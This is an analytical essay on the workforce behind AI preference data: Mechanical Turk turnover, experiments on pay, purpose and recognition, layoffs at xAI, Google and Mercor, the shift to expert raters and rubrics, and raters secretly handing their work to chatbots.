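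Difallah and colleagues found slower turnover than Stewart and colleagues, and estimated that half of the workers left in about 404 days. New workers arrived about as fast as others left, so the total stayed fairly stable. Workers who left the pool that one laboratory could reach might still have worked for others, which may explain part of the difference.

### A large workforce and a small dataset

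Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues counted workers directly in *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019), using records from TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. At least 250,810 people had completed a task through TurkPrime. Between 80,000 and 85,000 Americans did so each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of each year's workers were new.

The workforce is large and includes many newcomers, but a small group of experienced people did much of the work. The most active 5.7% of workers, about 4,800 people a year, completed 42.2% of the tasks. The 72.4% of workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks on their record did only 12.3%.

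Robinson and colleagues offer three explanations for this concentration. Experienced workers spend more time on the site, some use software that grabs attractive tasks as soon as they appear, and researchers exclude beginners. A common rule admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. About 35% of workers hadn't yet completed 100 tasks. Robinson and colleagues think such rules are the main cause.

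The paper's own figures suggest that differences in workers' time and speed, not just the 100-task requirement, account for much of the imbalance. 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks and 72.4% had completed fewer than 1,000, so about 37% were in between. Most of this middle group met the requirement, yet they and the beginners together did only about an eighth of the work. Dropping the requirement would let more people in, but most of them would probably do very little.

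A developer looking for raters on such a platform draws from a group much smaller than the platform's total workforce. Difallah and colleagues estimated that only about 2,450 of their 178,800 workers were available for their survey at any moment. Entry requirements exclude some of those, and the quickest of the rest take most of the tasks. If the developer then builds a permanent team from the people who did the most tasks, as Anthropic did, the dataset may gain no new raters even if half of the platform's workers are replaced every year.

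Paid pools differ from Wikipedia mainly in how much they depend on newcomers. Wikipedia's core needs them because some eventually replace the veterans. A developer with a good team of 30 raters doesn't need newcomers until someone leaves, and can then choose from thousands. The pool behind a particular model can therefore be tiny even when many people are willing to do the work.

Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July and gave no specific reason for the shutdown, which came as AI was taking over some of the simple work the site had offered. The head counts above end in 2019, so they can't show whether the site's workforce had begun to shrink before the closure.

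Its closure also makes paid raters harder to study. Anyone could post a task on Mechanical Turk and see who responded, which is how Difallah and colleagues surveyed its workers for five cents a response. Outsiders can't survey the workforce of a private supplier such as Surge AI this way.

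## How does pay change why people start, stay and leave?

A volunteer who loses interest in a project has little reason to carry on, but a paid rater still has the money as a reason to stay. Pay should therefore keep people longer and make their decision to leave depend more on what they could earn elsewhere. It can also keep people working after they have stopped concentrating, which retention figures don't measure.

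### What volunteers and paid workers want

Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so editing does little for their careers, but they still care what other editors think of them. In a 2011 Wikimedia Foundation survey, cited in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012), editors said that compliments and awards made them more likely to edit. Reputation matters in citizen science too, and *Scientists@Home* (2014) notes that projects often show volunteers how much they and others have contributed. Belief in a cause can make up for dull work, as it seems to have done for many OpenAssistant volunteers.

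Paid workers want income, but many have other motives too. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) cites a 2010 survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 27% of Indians and 14% of Americans called the site a primary source of income. About 20% of the Indians and 41% of the Americans said they did tasks because they were fun. *Finding meaning in a hopeless place?* (Kost, Fieseler and Wong, 2018) found that workers on the site drew meaning from earning money, improving themselves, doing some good and having contact with other people.

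The motives of the two groups therefore overlap a good deal. But these studies cover only people doing small tasks for small sums. A lawyer or chemist who rates answers for a high hourly fee may have quite different motives.

### The same task with and without pay

Comparing Wikipedia editors with paid raters mixes up the effect of money with the effect of doing different work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) avoided this by giving Mechanical Turk workers a task that volunteers had already done on Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project. Participants looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked any dip that a planet might have caused by passing in front of the star. The researchers used some graphs with simulated dips, so they knew the right answers.

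The researchers randomly assigned workers to be paid per mark, per graph or per minute. In a pilot, they set the rates so that anyone who worked like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under all three schemes. But the paid workers were much faster than the volunteers, and those paid per mark also marked many more dips. Workers paid per mark made about $11 an hour, and those paid per graph made about $8.

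For the main experiment, the researchers cut the two piece rates to bring hourly earnings closer together and recruited 356 new workers.

| Group | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Simulated dips found | Median session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | Not given |
| Fee per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 9 minutes |
| Fee per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 15 minutes |
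| Fee per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 18 minutes |

The paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers. This comparison is rough because the volunteers used a different version of the site, which sometimes asked them extra questions and may have slowed them down. The differences between the pay schemes are more reliable. Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and found more of the dips.

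The form of payment also affected how long people stayed. Workers paid per minute and workers paid per mark both earned $4.80 an hour, but the typical session was twice as long for those paid per minute. Perhaps hunting for dips to mark was more tiring, or perhaps a steadily rising total encouraged people to continue. Each person could take part only once, so the experiment can't show which scheme would have brought more people back later.

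### How much more work does higher pay buy?

Higher pay persuades people to do more work, but often not better work. In an experiment that Mason and Watts published in 2009, people sorted traffic-camera images at one of three pay grades, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. They could stop whenever they liked. Those on higher pay completed more tasks but were no more accurate, even though, according to *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* (2020), the rewards differed by a factor of ten. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt better paid than anyone else. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues observed something similar in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, according to Mao and colleagues.

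The two rounds of the planet experiment give a rough idea of how strongly workers respond to pay. In the pilot, workers earned an average of about $7.95 an hour and completed about 65 graphs per session. In the main experiment, they earned about $5.07 an hour and completed about 49. Pay was thus 57% higher in the pilot, and each worker did 33% more work. Dividing the change in work by the change in pay gives what economists call the elasticity of labour supply, here about 0.6.

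That estimate is crude. The researchers didn't randomly assign workers to the two rounds, and they ended each session after an hour or 200 graphs, which would have hidden some of the response. The estimate also leaves out any effect of pay on how many people turned up. Mao and colleagues describe a "flood" of workers during the pilot, after word of the good pay spread on workers' forums, but few afterwards. Some of the drop must have come from the rule that nobody could take part twice.

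Better pay may attract workers faster without attracting different people. Stewart and colleagues did not find that better-paid tasks on Mechanical Turk drew on a larger pool of workers, so a developer who raises pay may get more ratings from the same people.

Some people work less when pay rises because they stop once they reach an earnings target. Someone who wants to earn $10 needs to do 100 tasks at 10 cents each but only 50 at 20 cents. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, 16 workers stopped when they had earned exactly a dollar, which took 32 images, while only one stopped at $1.02 and nobody at 98 cents. But those 16 were less than 1% of participants, so earnings targets probably have little effect on the total supply of work.

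### When does a rater leave?

A simple model helps to show how pay changes attrition. A person keeps rating as long as

pay + the value of their interest in the work ≥ the value of the best alternative use of their time.

Suppose a new rater's interest in the work is worth $8 an hour to them, this value halves every month, and their best alternative is worth $5 an hour. Without pay, the rater leaves after about three weeks. If paid $3 an hour, the rater stays until the interest is worth only $2 an hour, which takes two months. If paid $5 an hour, the rater stays indefinitely, however little interest remains.

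The model's numbers are invented, but it suggests that paid pools should differ from Wikipedia in two ways. Volunteers lose interest at different times, so they tend to leave one by one, whereas a pay cut or a better offer from a rival affects all paid raters at once, and many may leave in the same week. Paid raters will also all stop if the company has no work for them, even if they want to continue.

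Rater pools may also lose different people than Wikipedia, where newcomers are most at risk of leaving. If a rival raises the value of the alternative to $9 while pay stays at $5, only raters whose interest is still worth at least $4 will stay. In this example, those are the raters in their first month. A pay cut could therefore drive out the most experienced raters first. This needs checking in a real pool, because the veterans may be people whose interest never faded, or experience may have made them faster and raised their earnings.

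### Does it help to explain what the work is for?

Interest has a value in the model, so a developer could try to raise interest instead of pay. Chandler and Kapelner tested this with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India. All the workers had the same job, clicking on the centres of cells in medical images, and had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz before earning anything. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents and so on down to 2 cents.

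The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. They thanked the first group and told them they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave the third group the same instructions as the second and warned them that nobody would keep their work.

| What the researchers told workers | Labelled at least one image | Labelled at least five |
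|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% |
| Nobody will keep the work | 72.3% | 34.3% |

Knowing the purpose of the work mainly encouraged people to continue. Among those who labelled one image, 57% of the group who knew the purpose labelled at least five, compared with 49% of the group who weren't told it. Knowing the purpose didn't make people significantly more accurate. Chandler and Kapelner also conclude that meaningful work lowers the wage people require, but the evidence for this is thin, because the two groups' average hourly earnings ($1.34 and $1.41) didn't differ significantly.

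Nearly three-quarters of the group whose work would be thrown away did the job anyway, for very little money, which shows how far pay can replace purpose. A volunteer project would probably keep fewer people if it announced that it would delete their contributions.

Volunteers can react to an explanation in the opposite way. *Research as Leisure* describes an experiment on a very large crowd-science platform that gave some volunteers information emphasising either the project's outcome or the labour it needed. Both kinds of information reduced participation but improved the quality of contributions.

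These results are compatible. The paid workers would otherwise have known nothing about the task's purpose, so learning it gave them a new reason to take part. Volunteers had come to the platform to help with science, and more detail probably let the less interested ones see that this project wasn't for them. An explanation might therefore enlarge a paid rater pool but reduce a volunteer one to people better suited to the work.

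### Awards and thanks

Recognition is another way to keep people without paying them. Wikipedia editors can give one another a "barnstar", a picture of a star posted on the recipient's page. Restivo and van de Rijt took 200 of the most productive 1% of active editors, none of whom had ever received a barnstar, and gave one to each of 100 chosen at random. Over the next 90 days, 14 of the 100 editors without an award made no edits, compared with 5 of the 100 who received one.

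The award also increased how much people did. Restivo and van de Rijt report that recipients' median productivity was 60% higher than non-recipients'. The published medians are 2.94 and 2.21 times the number of edits in the month before the award, a difference of only a third, so the 60% figure presumably excludes that month's edits from both totals.

In a follow-up published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt also gave awards to less prolific editors. Only the most prolific 1% did more work afterwards. Between the 91st and 99th percentiles, editors who received an award were more likely to stop contributing than those who didn't. However, the analysis of who stopped left out anyone who made no edits after the award, because they might not have seen it. This also excluded everyone who quit immediately, including 67 of the 200 editors in the lowest group, so the finding rests on a small and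 selective sample.

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a much larger experiment, in which awards helped newcomers. Gallus worked with experienced editors of the German Wikipedia to create an award for promising beginners. Each month for eleven months, Gallus screened out vandals and people who had edited only once or over fewer than five days, then chose 150 of the rest at random. Each winner received a message and a picture of an edelweiss, and an official page listed the winners' pseudonyms. The announcement didn't mention that the selection was random.

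| Period after the award | Active among winners | Active among other newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant until the fifth quarter. In the first month, about 14 awards kept one extra person active, which is a good result for an award that takes only time to run. Some winners later received higher awards, which may have helped sustain the effect. The award slowed attrition, but about three-quarters of the winners were still inactive by the fourth quarter.

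The two sets of results may differ because an official committee gave the German newcomers their awards, whereas individual editors give barnstars. Gallus also found that winners were more likely to join discussions with other editors (19% in the first month, compared with 13% of the others), which suggests that the award made them feel part of the community. Raters who work alone have no community, so a badge may mean less to them.

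Thanking new Wikipedia editors also made them more likely to stay, but did not increase the time they contributed. Bayer (2020) reports this in *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia*, based on experiments with the site's "thanks" button on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish editions. Nieman Lab notes that editors otherwise tend to hear about their work only when someone undoes it.

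For a rater pool, who receives recognition matters as much as whether it works. Barnstars led some of Wikipedia's busiest editors to do more, which would concentrate the work further. Thanking beginners keeps more people involved without increasing anyone's workload, which better suits a developer who wants a broad range of opinions.

### Can payment weaken the wish to help?

Some economists and psychologists argue that payment can weaken people's existing wish to help, an effect they call crowding out. Volunteers may enjoy feeling generous and want others to see them that way, but money makes the same act look like a job. A reward may also feel like an attempt to control them. In the simple model of when raters leave, pay would then reduce the value of a person's interest in the work. If paying $1 an hour reduced that value by $3, people would leave sooner than if they were unpaid.

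*Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* reviews the best-known evidence, an experiment in Israel that Gneezy and Rustichini reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. Participants received 60 shekels for taking a test resembling an IQ test, and some also earned a piece rate of 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels. Those on the two higher piece rates performed better than those with no piece rate, but those on 0.1 shekels performed worse.

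But a German experiment with the same test and a similar range of rewards got a different result. The group on the lowest piece rate, one cent, did better than both the group with no piece rate and the group on the highest. The other differences were not statistically significant. Perhaps participants in the two experiments understood a tiny payment differently, but the conflicting results make it unwise to treat the Israeli result as a general law.

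Neither experiment closely resembles volunteering, because everyone received a fee for taking part and sat a test rather than helping anyone. The planet experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its volunteers and paid workers were different people. A better test would pay a random half of a project's existing volunteers for a while, then stop paying them and compare how many in each half continued.

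Crowding out should matter little for people who became raters to earn money, since they had no unpaid commitment to lose. The danger is greatest when a project starts paying its volunteers, especially if it offers only a token amount. If a volunteer project like OpenAssistant started paying five cents a comparison, it might lose some of its contributors' goodwill without giving them enough money to stay. A proper hourly wage would probably keep them, but the project would have to go on paying it.

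Points and prizes are a milder risk. They can be recognition, as the edelweiss award was, or they can make a hobby feel like a badly paid job. The newcomers in Gallus's study didn't know about the award before they won it, so they couldn't have been editing to get it. But a points system announces its rewards in advance, so people can start working for the points. They may then stop when they have enough, or rush through the tasks to collect more.

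### Raters who stay but stop paying attention

Volunteers who get bored usually leave, but bored workers who are paid per task can stay and put in less effort, without changing the number of active raters. Raters can easily do this when comparing AI answers, because picking one at random still completes the task.

Workers take less care when they think nobody will check. Chandler and Kapelner told some workers that their work would be thrown away, and those workers were about 7 percentage points less accurate than workers who were told nothing about its purpose. Accuracy was also about 14 points lower for people who had already labelled more than ten images. Fatigue may explain some of that drop, but pay had also fallen to 2 cents an image by then, and people who labelled many images may have been hasty from the start.

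Workers paid for their time are less tempted to rush but more tempted to do nothing. In the planet experiment, workers paid by the minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other two groups. They were still the most accurate, so a developer would probably have accepted the extra idleness on that task.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random to save effort. If c is the share judged carefully and p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, then

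chance of recording A = c × p + (1 − c) × 1/2.

Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer answer A. If raters are careful only half the time and choose at random otherwise, A's share of the votes falls to 55%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 5. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many ratings. On a close comparison like this, 100 raters who are careful half the time therefore provide about as much information as 25 who are always careful. The developer loses about as much information as if 75 careful raters had left, even though all 100 stayed.

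Careless rating is hard to detect because preferences have no answer key. A rater who disagrees with an expert may have been careless or may simply have different tastes. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which doesn't penalise unusual opinions. A company can then base part of the pay on the results, either by paying a fixed bonus to anyone above a threshold or by raising pay in proportion to the score.

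In their model, extra checks help more with proportional pay than with a fixed bonus. Both schemes fall short of what would be possible if the company could see exactly how careful each rater is, but the shortfall shrinks as the company checks more comparisons. If it checks 400 per rater instead of 100, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay and to about 44% with a fixed bonus. These theoretical results assume that raters weigh effort against money, and real people may respond differently.

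Financial incentives have improved crowdworkers' accuracy. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen that compared many ways of encouraging Mechanical Turk workers. Social and psychological encouragement had no measurable effect. The two most effective schemes tied workers' pay to other workers' answers, and each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. One of them punished disagreement, which may be reasonable when a question has a right answer, but raters who lose money for disagreeing will learn to guess the majority's answer, and the developer will lose the differences of opinion that a broad pool should provide.

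Fear of punishment can also drive away careful workers. Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped looking for planets, and a significant share said they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some worried that a rejection would damage their record and keep them from getting other jobs, while others didn't want to supply bad data. Careless workers have less reason to quit over bad data. Telling good raters that they are doing well might keep some whom higher pay alone would not.

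Random answers weaken the data, but tired raters could also bias it in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under sustained stress may begin to favour different answers, perhaps ones that offer immediate and intense emotional reassurance. If raters under the same conditions shifted the same way, collecting more of their ratings wouldn't cancel out the bias. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary answers. A company could test it by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a long shift and checking whether their choices moved the same way.

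## Who decides when paid rating ends?

On 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI told at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok, by email that their jobs were over. They lost access to the company's systems immediately. About 1,500 people had worked on the team, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, so xAI dismissed about a third of it. The company called these workers "AI tutors", and Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* describes their job as categorising raw data and putting it in context, which covers more than rating answers.

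The pool could shrink even if the tutors stayed interested. To separate a company's decisions from those of its raters, a researcher could divide the number of people who worked in a given month by the number the company offered work to. Suppose 1,000 people rate answers in January and 400 of them still do so in June, so ordinary retention is 40%. If the company offered June work to only 500 of the original group, then 80% of those who could continue did so, and the company's decisions account for 500 of the 600 losses.

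Companies don't generally publish how many people they offer work, but xAI's later hiring gives a clue. The company dismissed most of its generalists to concentrate on specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, and promised to make its specialist team ten times larger. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that in June 2026 xAI stopped hiring specialists too. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites people familiar with the company, who said that the pause was probably temporary and that recruiters had more applicants than they could process, so xAI didn't stop for lack of interest.

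Too few newcomers stayed at Wikipedia, whereas xAI had people waiting to join. xAI's team that month included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That may be well short of tenfold growth, but xAI didn't say how many specialists it had started with.

### Contracts that end without warning

Google buys much of its rating through other companies, chiefly Hitachi's GlobalLogic. In August 2025, more than 200 of the contractors who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to Goreja in *Business Standard*, citing *Wired*. Some of them feared that they had trained the AI systems that would replace them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, managers told some workers that the project was in a "ramp-down", while other workers believed they had lost their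 jobs for complaining about pay and conditions.

The workers had been in dispute with GlobalLogic for months. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 a union filed a complaint alleging that a new company policy restricted workers' discussions of pay. The policy came after Ricardo Levario, who led tasks for a team of "super-raters", sent colleagues a survey about pay and benefits. The complaint doesn't prove that retaliation caused the August cuts. But whether the cause was a shrinking project, retaliation or automation, Google or its supplier made the decision, not the raters.

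The cut probably removed only a small part of Google's pool. A *Guardian* report, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), refers to "thousands" of people training Google's AI. Even if there were only 2,000, losing 200 would reduce the pool by a tenth.

Some projects end almost as soon as a worker joins. Katya, a former journalist who had lost marketing work to AI, took a job with Mercor, a startup that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor added her to a channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Two days later the project stopped, and a few days after that a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Katya had been counting on the money for a flat deposit. Her story appears in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to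 replace them") (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers.

Katya's one-month retention would be zero if measured on that project alone. Yet when Mercor offered her another job within days, she signed up on a Sunday evening, attended a training session 45 minutes later and worked until she had to sleep. The second project had enough workers but too few tasks, so work came in bursts. Managers would announce that new tasks were half an hour away, and everyone then raced to complete them before they ran out.

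A larger Mercor project, Musen, had people analyse videos for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Workers expected it to last until December 2025, but it ended suddenly before then. One contractor complained that Mercor had dumped "thousands of people", according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, though that figure is the worker's description rather than a count.

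Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the buyer or the rater ended the work. One Mercor worker told Business Insider in November 2025 that the company had closed a project and replaced it with a similar one at $10 less an hour. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first and required harder work in the same time. Someone who turns down such an offer has chosen to leave, but only because the buyer changed the terms. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described projects where demands rose while pay and time allowances fell. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and recruited others, so a project could stay the same size while its members changed.

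These accounts show that buyers can cause large and sudden losses, but not that buyers cause most attrition. Journalists are more likely to hear from people who wanted the work and lost it than from people who got bored after a week and stopped logging in. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union study of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, discusses waiting for work and losing access to it as separate problems. Retention researchers should also separate them, because a person who is waiting may still come back.

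### A supplier's staff are not its raters

Scale AI, another company that sells training data, laid off dozens of its own employees in December 2026 from the team that serves leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale had about 1,300 full-time staff by the middle of the year. The company also says it has a network of more than 700,000 people with degrees. The staff win contracts and run projects, while people in the network do most of the writing and rating. A supplier's staff and rater numbers could therefore change independently.

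Scale did cut raters in October 2025, when it let go a team of generalist contractors, according to Business Insider. Meta had bought nearly half of the company earlier that year, and several other customers, including direct competitors of Meta, had then paused their business with Scale. Raters can therefore lose work because of a deal between two companies, however good their ratings are. If the customers take the same projects to another supplier, the raters may find work there, and counts of raters at the first supplier will overstate the loss.

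### From general pools to specialists

xAI and Scale both dropped generalists while the market for specialists was growing. Ordinary raters can tell whether an answer is clear and polite, but they may prefer one that merely sounds clever. According to 科技迷M, developers worried that chatbots trained on such ratings had become fluent without becoming reliable enough for professional work. They began paying lawyers, bankers, doctors and others to define what a good piece of work looks like.

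Pay for this work varies widely. The highest rates in the table below come from recruiters' advertisements that Bloomberg examined, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The two averages come from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who has a commercial interest in making rivals' pay look low.

| Work | Pay per hour | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
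| Average at Scale AI and Surge AI | About $30 | Mercor's chief executive, 2025 |
| Copywriting for Mercor | From $45 | Recruiter's advertisement |
| Average at Mercor | $95 | Mercor's chief executive, 2025 |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | Recruiters' advertisements, 2026 |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | Recruiters' advertisements, 2026 |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | Recruiters' advertisements, 2026 |

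An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when work comes and goes. Someone who gets ten hours in a week at $95 earns $950, as much as a full-time worker on $23.75 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid trainers as expendable. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, had months without work between rushed projects.

Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) also puts the number of experts Mercor places with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the tens of thousands. Scale's figure of 700,000 is a much weaker guide to the size of its rater pool, because it counts people in the company's network, who may not have any work. Mechanical Turk similarly advertised half a million workers, but only a small fraction of them were ever available to a given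 buyer.

Only some of Mercor's 30,000 workers are raters. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) lists reviewing AI-generated work and evaluating answers among their tasks, but also demonstrating how they solve problems. Others write ideal answers or invent questions that the current model gets wrong. In one kind of project, teams of professionals act out the work of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more documents for later tests. All of this work supplies human knowledge, but much of it isn't preference data.

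### Does specialisation thin the pool?

A pool can grow while the number of people judging each subject falls. Suppose a developer replaces 1,500 generalists, any of whom might judge any question, with 3,000 specialists spread evenly over 100 fields. The pool has doubled, but each field has only 30 people. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors did half of the work for its whole dataset. If five of the 30 specialists in a field also did half of the work there, and the other 25 shared the rest equally, the effective number of raters in that field would be about 17.

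High pay could further reduce the number of raters. A budget of $100,000 buys about 3,300 hours at $30 an hour, enough for about 67 people to work 50 hours each. At $400 an hour, it buys 250 hours, enough for five lawyers to work 50 hours each. The developer could instead hire 50 lawyers for five hours each, but it would have to recruit, train and check all 50.

There is little direct evidence of how many people cover each field. A former Mercor employee told Gazetteer SF that a manager had run a project requiring PhD-level computer science and had one relative do most of it. This is a single anonymous allegation about an unusual episode, so it isn't evidence about ordinary projects. But it suggests that even a company with 30,000 active experts can leave a project to one person if nobody checks who is doing the work.

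A few judges can be as reliable as many on a question of fact, such as whether a proof in physics is sound. The number of judges matters more where competent people disagree, such as over how cautious legal advice should be or whether a joke is funny. xAI recruited comedians, and another company advertised for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. A few comedians may know a lot about what makes a joke work, but they can't represent the variety of people who will hear it.

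Some developers also give the work to their own employees. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta had assigned elite engineers to label data. They belonged to a unit of 6,500 people, not all of whom did the labelling. Many were so unhappy that Stan describes the unit as in "open revolt", and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". An employee who refuses to rate may have to give up their career at the company, so a pool of drafted staff could keep its numbers long after most of its members had stopped caring about the work. The raters would also have similar jobs at one employer.

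### When machines do the judging

A developer can also stop needing a rater because a machine makes the judgment instead. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how this could work by using AI feedback to make a chatbot less harmful.

1. The chatbot wrote two answers to a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.

2. Another model read both answers together with a principle chosen at random from a short written list, and judged which answer fitted the principle better. The probability it gave to each answer became the label.

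3. Anthropic combined these labels with human judgments of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both.

The final data contained 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. AI supplied 57% of the total, including all of the harmlessness labels. Human judgment about harm still came in through the principles the AI applied, but a handful of researchers had set that standard for comparisons that crowdworkers would otherwise have judged.

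Written scoring guides, usually called rubrics, extend the idea to professional work. An expert lists what a good answer to a question must contain and gives each item a weight. A rubric for a tax memo might give 40 points for identifying the right rule, 30 for applying it correctly, 20 for mentioning the deadline and 10 for clear writing. A memo that only identifies the rule and mentions the deadline scores 60. Either a person or an AI model can do the marking, and the model can repeat it as many times as the developer likes.

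Rubrics make it harder to see how much rating depends on a few people. If one lawyer writes 20 rubrics and the developer scores 500 answers against each, the lawyer's standards determine 10,000 scores. A count of tasks completed would include only the 20 rubrics, and a count of hours worked would include only the time spent writing them. To find the effective number of raters, a researcher would have to credit each rubric's author with every score based on it.

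A developer can also keep using a rubric after its author leaves. The developer needs that person again only for new questions, and there is little point in paying for questions that the model already answers well. This may be why Mercor's projects tend to get harder. Katya's first project required rubrics, while a later, almost identical one also required questions that the model would fail. As models improve, such questions take longer to find, and an expert may have nothing left to teach them within a few months.

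Evaluating software requires even less human judgment, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Opinion and fatigue don't affect the results, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so a program can pass them all and still be confusing to use.

The leading laboratories still don't publish how much they rely on human versus machine judgment, and reporting from 2026 describes pay and types of work but not that split. The reporting suggests that experts increasingly write the standards machines use to judge answers, whereas earlier raters judged each answer themselves. A developer could therefore use more human expertise than before while asking people to compare far fewer answers. If so, a fall in the number of human comparisons would show that fewer people influenced the model directly, but not that people had less influence overall.

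### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Raters can also automate their own work. A retail expert at Mercor had to write questions that an AI model couldn't answer, and the company cut the time allowed for each task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. 科技迷M reports that data companies strictly forbid this and that their staff describe filtering out AI-written work as a constant battle.

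The retail expert was writing questions, but a rater comparing two answers could use a chatbot even more easily by pasting in both and copying its choice. The head count would stay the same while the number of independent judges fell. Suppose 100 raters each supply 1% of a dataset, and 40 of them secretly use the same chatbot. Counting the chatbot as one judge with 40% of the work, the sum of the squared shares is

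60 × 0.01² + 0.40² = 0.166,

so the effective number of judges is 1 divided by 0.166, or about 6. If the 40 were divided equally among four chatbots with quite different preferences, the figure would be about 22. Both are rough, since a chatbot may answer differently depending on how a person words the request.

Ordinary quality checks could make the problem worse. Raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, which looks like careful work. They might also do well on the self-consistency test that Liu and colleagues propose, because a chatbot that sees the same comparison twice may well choose the same answer both times. A developer that rewards consistency could end up giving more work to the raters who rely most on chatbots.

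Anthropic's Constitutional AI shows that AI labels can be useful, but in that case the company chose the model, wrote its instructions and knew which comparisons it had labelled. When raters secretly use chatbots, the developer doesn't know which model was used, how it was prompted or which labels it produced, and pays human rates for judgments it could have bought for less than a cent each. There is no good public estimate of how common this is among specialist raters. The retail expert's experience suggests that shorter deadlines encourage it, so tightening deadlines may reduce the amount of human judgment a developer gets per hour.

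### Is demand for human judgment growing?

The prediction that AI feedback would end human rating looks wrong so far. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work and research. AI developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals' standards, and Malone reports that Mercor recently raised another $250 million.

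None of these figures measures the size of a rater pool, though. Investors fund a company based on what they expect it to earn. The share of experts on Prolific could have risen because experts joined or because other people left. A platform can also hire heavily without growing. If it has 30,000 active workers and replaces a fifth of them every month, it must recruit 6,000 a month to stay the same size, and it will advertise widely to find them.

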